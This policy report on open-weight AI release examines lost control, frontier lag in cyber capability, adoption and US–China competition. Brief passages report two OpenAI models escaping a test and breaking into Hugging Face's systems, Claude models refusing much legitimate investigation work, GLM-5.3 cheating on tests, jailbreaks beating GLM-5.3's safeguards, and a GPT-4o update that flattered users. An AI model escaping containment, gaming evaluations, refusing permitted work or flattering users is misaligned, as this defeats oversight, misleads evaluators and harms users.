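# Open Release and Strategic Protection of Advanced AI Models: The Policy Options

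## What is open release, and what control does it give up?

Open release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A model released this way is called open-weight. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and people use it remotely. As of late 2026, the leading American companies keep their most capable models closed, while the strongest open-weight models come from China.

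Publishing a model lets researchers examine it directly, lets a small firm build on work it could not afford to repeat, and lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere. It also gives the same abilities to criminals and rival governments, and nobody can take them back. Governments and developers have therefore looked for ways to keep some of the benefits while holding back the most dangerous or strategically valuable abilities. They can share a model with selected users, restrict access by law, build protections into the model or into the sites that distribute it, make publication depend on test results, or restrict the models of a rival country. How much any of these measures can achieve depends on what control a developer has before publication and what it loses afterwards.

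### Weights and what people do with them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. Much of what the model learns ends up in the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put their size at 1.56 terabytes.

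Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to go through someone who can, usually by way of an API, an interface through which outside software sends requests to the model's provider. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer without sharing the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a criminal might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. In distillation, a developer collects a large number of answers from one model and trains a second model to reproduce them, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. Because distillation requires only answers, it also works on closed models.

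Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who look into suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards inside the model and run it without the ones outside.

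### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an AI developer to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

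This definition lets a developer describe data that it cannot share. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) therefore reserves a stricter class, "fully open source", for systems that come with everything a person needs to reproduce them, such as the OLMo models of the American research institute Ai2. A current example is the Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its developers published the weights and code under a permissive licence and identified every training dataset, all of which are public.

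An ordinary open-weight release contains much less than a fully open one and may carry conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without training code. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it sells access to hosted models and its group earns more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and not claiming more than that.

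Licence conditions mostly restrain people who already intended to follow them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's models to military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade. For security, the weights matter most, because someone can misuse a model without its training data or the code used to train it. But weights alone are little help to a scientist who wants to know where a model's biases came from.

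### The range of release

Between secrecy and full publication there are several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed them along a scale on which outside scrutiny becomes easier, and control of misuse harder, with each step towards openness. In simplified form the steps are these:

| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What the user gains |
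|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Observe all use, change the model, switch it off, even hide its existence | Nothing directly |
| Selected users, on the developer's servers | Vet each user, log requests, end access for one user or all | Early use, sometimes with deeper access for research |
| Public app or API | Screen requests, close accounts, patch or withdraw the model for everyone at once | Immediate use without special hardware; fine-tuning where the provider offers it |
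| Downloadable weights | Publish a newer version, ask distribution sites to remove copies, go to court over the licence | Privacy, free adaptation, a choice of provider, and use that no company can end |
| Weights with data and code | The same as for downloadable weights | The means to audit the training and repeat it |

A developer loses the most control when it goes from offering a model through a public API to releasing it as a downloadable file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) attributes this to a model being both a tool and information. Someone who visits a website can use the tool without holding the information needed to recreate it. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It lets the provider choose which users to admit and which purposes to allow, limit the number of requests (which also hinders distillation), and remove an ability that later proves harmful. OpenAI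 ran an early version with its GPT-3 models, sorting uses into those it considered safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case.

A developer that releases a model as files controls only which files it releases, and Shevlane argues that no selection of files can allow the good uses while preventing all the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried a selective release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online and complete the chatbot.

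The same distinction matters when a developer wants to limit a model to trusted users, because the developer can cancel a login but can't revoke access to weights that someone has already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved one by one. The following month, CyberScoop reported, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion also leaked in 2022, according to Solaiman, 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first let people try a hosted version.

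Hosting a model does not guarantee control either. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and thieves may steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Monitoring helps only if the provider can recognise misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the example of searching software for security holes, which looks much the same whether the searcher means to fix or exploit them. The paper cautions against assuming that closed release is inherently safe.

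Open models often attract users because the developer gives up control. Providers of closed models retire them regularly, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that this makes it impossible to repeat research done with them. A downloaded model stays as it is. Its user also isn't tied to a single seller's prices. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for it, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

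In practice, a model's size limits this independence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model will run on a top-end Apple desktop computer, but few people own machines that could hold Kimi K3. Most of those who want it will rent it from a company that has downloaded it. Willison counted seven of these companies on one marketplace the day the weights came out. They can see and refuse requests, even though Moonshot cannot.

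Shevlane considers a political objection to structured access, which is that it leaves a few companies to decide who may use a powerful technology and for what. Shevlane replies that publication does not distribute that power either, because it lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. Governments or independent bodies could make the decisions about access instead of the companies. But this answer depends on the quality of those bodies, and the objection still largely holds where none has the authority to overrule a developer.

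### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and advised people to switch, but it could not have removed the old one from anybody's computer.

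Distribution sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deleting them does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Nobody can recall a published open-source program either, yet much of the world depends on open-source software. When the maintainers of a program discover a security hole, they publish a corrected version, and most users have good reason to install it because the hole endangers them. But with an open model, the dangerous feature may be an ability, such as helping to plan a cyberattack, and the people who want that ability have every reason to keep the version that has it. The harm falls on third parties, who cannot protect themselves by installing an update.

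Repairs are also slower to reach users who do want them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by two organisations including the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, concedes that an update works only if the developers who built on the model choose to adopt it. A firm that has fine-tuned the old weights must repeat that work on the new ones. Outsiders also can't easily make the repair themselves. A programmer can fix a bug in source code by rewriting the line, but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that modifying an AI system properly takes the software that prepared the data and the software that trained the model, as well as the results of the training. Most open-weight releases include only the results of the training.

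A developer cannot reverse an open release, but can still open a closed model later. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, though everyone who would have used the open model goes without it in the meantime.

### How the dispute arose

The dispute over open release predates today's chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator. The company withheld the full version for fear of malicious use and released four sizes in stages over nine months, the largest in November. Meta made downloadable language models popular from 2023 with its first Llama models, which, like GPT-2, are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests and showed that an open model from China could come close to the American frontier, the most capable models of the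 day. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2. Meta moved the other way in April 2026 and launched its Muse Spark model without open weights, which The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) called a break with the Llama heritage. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and put the weights online eleven days later. By then the dispute concerned models near the frontier. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October.

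### Marginal risk

People who favour publication often reply to warnings about a new model that its dangerous knowledge is already available. Analysts can test this claim by estimating the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed a procedure for estimating it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

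In two trial analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. Both judgments concern the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected such judgments to change as models improved.

How much control an open release gives up depends heavily on what is already public. Before the last stage of the GPT-2 release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of texts by different sizes of the model. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and a medium-sized one 6.07. The next largest was already public, and OpenAI said the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to publish the largest. If the medium-sized model had been the best one available, publishing the largest would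 have added 0.84 points, more than four times as much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar comparison for gpt-oss-120b, which did about as well on a biology test as DeepSeek and Moonshot models that anyone could already download.

The GPT-2 figures also show a weakness in this way of counting. Someone who would have refused to go directly from the medium model to the largest might have accepted both of the smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and since nobody can withdraw it, a mistaken release makes later ones look safer than they otherwise would. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their procedure cannot settle by itself whether to publish.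 It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought to ask about.

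## How far behind the frontier are open models, and who uses them?

How much risk a new release adds depends on how good the published models already are. In most 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. A six-month lag means an open model performs about as well as the best closed models did six months earlier.

### The lag in cyber capability

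Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had put it at six to ten months.

AISI tested two Chinese models that were candidates for the strongest open model in this field, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight called for at least ten years of experience. AISI then measured how much earlier closed models with similar success rates had been released. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026,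 did about as well as two American models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure of seven months comes from a longer test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack without human help. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in this field. The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model of the time, and other open models can be further behind.

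AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls halfway through a range, it's also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

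In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar ones.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 did not repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from the same range and from ExploitBench, a benchmark (standard test) from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures, for each one, how far the model gets towards an exploit, a working attack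 that uses the flaw.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes called these findings preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

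Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's own score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model with restricted access. There are good reasons to take Z.ai's score seriously, even though developers have an interest in high scores. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity* (Jessie, 2026) gives Z.ai's figure for the older GLM-5.2 as 24.4%, which agrees with what AISI and CAISI measured. Japan's AI Safety Institute then ran its own evaluation and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

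AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

In September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview about five months earlier and limited it to selected defenders because it expected other models to catch up. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and benefits if customers or legislators come to see Chinese models as dangerous. But CAISI, which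 has no product to sell, had already judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues cite that assessment, dated 17 September.

The research group Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of cyber capability and found that it matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at other cyber tasks.

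Open models had improved further by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. AISI concluded that the gap between open models and the frontier had stayed about the same, while the capability anyone could download had risen.

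### Estimates of the general gap

Epoch AI also estimates the lag across all kinds of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the leading open models since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

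CAISI tends to estimate longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a spring assessment of V4-Pro, which AISI later placed five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The most recent general estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, where the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. He included Ergo, an open model from Amazon.

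| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
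| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These estimates use different tests and models, so the fall from eight months in the first row to 93 days near the bottom doesn't prove that open models are catching up. Small differences in score are also unreliable. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model much newer than those K2.6 seems to match.

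### Why a single figure misleads

A model can be close to the frontier at one task and far behind at another. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5. On turning flaws into working attacks the same model was more than 20 points behind. (Even the small lead is doubtful. As Jessie points out, Z.ai's Chinese documentation also gives the CyberGym score as 83.5%, which would put GLM-5.3 just behind.)

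Models with the same general score can differ in cyber ability. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on a widely used index of general ability in August. Yet GLM-5.3's reported score on ExploitBench was well above K3's. Open models also don't always lag further behind in cyber than they do overall. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall in CAISI's tests but five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, though the two institutes measured the lag differently. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the opposite pattern, with a longer lag in cyber.

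AISI warns against drawing conclusions from the cyber results about any other ability, so the estimate of four to seven months is no guide to when an open model might help someone make a biological weapon.

Benchmark scores can make a model look better than it is. Developers know the public tests and can train for them, and old tests become too easy to separate good models from better ones. On a test of difficult science questions reported in Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, K3 and GPT-5.5 both score 93.5%, and all six models compared score between 91.0% and 94.1%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark belongs to the period in which it was created, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set of benchmarks.

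Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 getting correct answers by breaking the rules in tests separate from its attack scenarios. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would have overrated the model.

Other features of the method make the lag look shorter than it is. AISI counts from the closed model's release, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. The count also stops when the open model is released. If closed models keep improving and no better open model follows for three months, the gap grows during that time, and the count misses it.

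For someone who wants to misuse a model, however, the lag may be much shorter than any of these figures. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the same tests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A criminal with no special access may therefore get more help from an open model than from a more capable closed one that refuses.

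### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes. Most of the model is divided into 896 "experts", and only 16 of these process any one token. This greatly reduces the computation but doesn't reduce the memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and the whole model has to stay accessible. At the 1.56 terabytes that Willison reported, the weights alone would require nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The user needs more memory for the text that the model is processing.

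Anyone who can't buy a machine of this size can rent time on one. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it strong on short technical tasks. A small criminal group could probably rent the hardware too, but unlike a state, it would leave a payment record and depend on a company that might cut it off.

Most customers pay a hosting company by the token. Jessie, an executive at a firm that resells access to models, gives GLM-5.3's list price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Per-token prices are hard to compare between models because one model may use many more tokens than another to finish the same job.

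AISI's cost figures allow a rough correction. A run of 100 million tokens on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the cost per task on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
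| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

V4-Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but about 45 times cheaper per task, which suggests that it used more tokens to do the same work. GLM-5.2, by contrast, saved more per task than per token. A buyer comparing Kimi K3 with a closed rival would also have to account for token use. These figures are limited because AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, and because tasks that both models always solve are likely to be the easier ones. On harder tasks, a cheap model that fails repeatedly can cost more overall.

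### Who uses open models

Data on adoption are much weaker than data on capability. Download counts, such as the three million a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are the easiest figures to find, but they count file transfers and are a poor measure of use. One company's servers may download the same model many times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Download counts are especially uninformative for a model like K3, which most people use through a host.

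Token volume is a better guide to actual use. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Fireworks published its figure in a blog post announcing a funding round, and the OpenAI figure is several months older and leaves out everyone who uses the ChatGPT app. Customers also tend to use more tokens when they are cheap, so a large volume need not mean a large share of spending or useful work. The total doesn't show how much of the traffic goes to Chinese models.

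No comparable figure exists for how many American firms run Chinese models, and the evidence is mostly impressionistic. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as capturing Silicon Valley's attention, and Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai was gaining traction among Western developers. These reports show interest, but they don't distinguish firms that briefly tried a model from firms that built products on it.

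The direction of change is clearer. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Cloutier and colleagues go further, saying that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. This judgment of the models' abilities makes wider use plausible but does not measure it.

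Better surveys would fill only part of the gap in data on who uses open models. Firms that run a model on their own machines, often for privacy, don't report their use to anyone, and neither do criminals.

### How long a lead lasts

Two cases from 2026 suggest that restricting only closed models would keep an ability out of general circulation for four or five months. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has comparable skill at building exploits, in August. Mythos 5 appeared in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably on AISI's new ranges, were online in November. Both gaps are within the range that AISI had estimated in July.

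Defenders could gain more time if a developer gave them a model before announcing it. Critics allege that Chinese developers owe part of their speed to distilling American models. If they are right, American companies might also lengthen the lead by finding a way to stop this. But the lead could just as easily shrink, and two cases, both concerning cyber capability, are weak evidence for a forecast.

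Banning only American companies from releasing open models would do little to extend the lead. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind the frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone who lost access to Ergo because of the ban could download the stronger Kimi model instead.

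## Does open release strengthen or weaken a country competing with China?

Many supporters of open release believe it strengthens the United States, because the country whose models the world builds on gains customers and influence. Opponents reply that a published model gives China's army and companies free use of something an American company spent heavily to make.

Both sides say they want American leadership, but they use the phrase for three different aims, and a policy can serve one while damaging another. The first is keeping a capability lead, which means having more powerful models than China. The second is getting firms and governments around the world to build on American models. The third is preventing misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists.

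### The letter of July 24, 2026

The argument intensified when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) described reports that the Trump administration was considering banning Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

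The signatories argue that American leadership will depend less on any single frontier model than on a "strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector". They say open weights let a startup or university build on an advanced model without training one, create competition that lowers prices, and free customers from depending on a single provider. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but they consider closed models risky too and believe that openness helps defenders. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas.

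The letter never mentions China. Its examples are American factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, so it makes a stronger case for the domestic benefits of open models than for their value in competing with other countries.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter on August 2 and credited Microsoft with organising it. A day later Microsoft's copy listed more than 270, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

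Forlini thinks some of the signatories' concern is genuine but says they also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would pay less if Chinese models kept prices down. OpenAI sells closed models, so its reasons for signing are less obvious. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears the government deciding which models a company may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market.

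On the day the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest companies that had not signed, as those with most to gain from a crackdown. Two of the three had signed by August 3, so a wish to suppress open competitors does not explain their position well, although a company gives up very little by signing a letter.

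### Does adoption bring influence?

The Trump administration had linked open models to international competition a year earlier. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for worldwide adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards. The full text, held in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

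Governments, universities and small firms that can't afford to train a frontier model can adapt an open one to their own language and laws and build it into their software. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that the country that supplies these models will collect the commercial returns and gain lasting influence over security and standards.

On some measures China is becoming that country. By Just Security's figures, Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, and developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The study found that the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.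 OpenRouter's data exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Just Security concedes that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue.

Open models have so far brought China little revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The lead economist of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, reports in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) that the growth of open models has not yet reduced what firms spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. American closed models still lead if leadership is measured by income. China's gains are among developers who learn and adapt its models.

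It's also unclear that using a country's model makes anyone dependent on that country. The July letter recommends open weights because they prevent lock-in, but customers who can easily leave an American company can also switch to another country's model. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fortune reports that it has since built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Harvey says beats American frontier systems at complex legal tasks. Harvey's earlier investment in American models did not stop it from building on a Chinese one, and nothing obliges it to stay with Moonshot.

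Dependence is more plausible where the model comes with other products. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular open models. If developers tune those models for Chinese chips, a buyer who wants the model has a reason to consider the hardware too. The Action Plan likewise envisages offering allies American chips, models, software and standards in "full-stack" packages. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised this as an attempt to make partners dependent on American ecosystems. An ally that wants independence may accept American open weights and refuse the rest of the package.

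### If American companies hold back

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) warned that rules penalising open models at home would cede global leadership in them to other countries. By most measures the United States has already lost that leadership. The Takshashila Institution judged that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lagged behind Chinese ones in coding and agentic tasks. Even American companies use Chinese models to fill the gap. Brookings recounts that when two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Claude models refused much of the investigation work, and Hugging Face turned to a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

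No law had prevented American companies from publishing something better. They kept their best models closed, presumably because they earn more by selling access, and a promise not to restrict open models would not change that incentive. Brookings expects people everywhere to adopt the best model, regardless of which country it comes from. If that is right, the United States can win these users only with an open model that matches or beats the Chinese ones, and letting companies publish will not be enough if they release only their weaker models.

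### What published weights give a rival

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, gave reasons for protecting models in *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report. It warned that rival countries could build the weights of American models into military and intelligence systems, where the developer would never see them being used. It also warned that rival firms could spend the money they saved by using these models on products and marketing, and that engineers could learn from a model's design how to build their own. NTIA said the size of these effects was unknown.

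Chinese military researchers have used American open models. Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters reported that six researchers had used an early version of Meta's Llama as the base for a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta called the use unauthorised. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reported that researchers at AVIC, a state-owned defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while other AI programs reacted to the opponent's manoeuvres. In a simulation, this raised the system's jamming scores by about 25 to 31%. Cheung also reported that researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in military exercises.

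All of this was research, and the results were modest. ChatBIT reportedly outperformed Vicuna-13B, another small model derived from Llama. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, cautions that people who develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that Meta called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant compared with China's own investment in AI.

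Since then the Chinese army has found suppliers at home. Recorded Future considers it very likely that the army rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents the army published over three years. They found requests for DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek models. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. These requests don't prove that the systems worked. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some Chinese military institutions remain sceptical of DeepSeek.

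An American open model therefore helps the Chinese army today only if it does something that Chinese models don't. Llama 2 may have done so in 2023. Amazon's Ergo, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably doesn't, except perhaps at particular tasks. The free-transfer argument is strongest against the open release of an American frontier model, which has not happened.

### Would it save China computing power?

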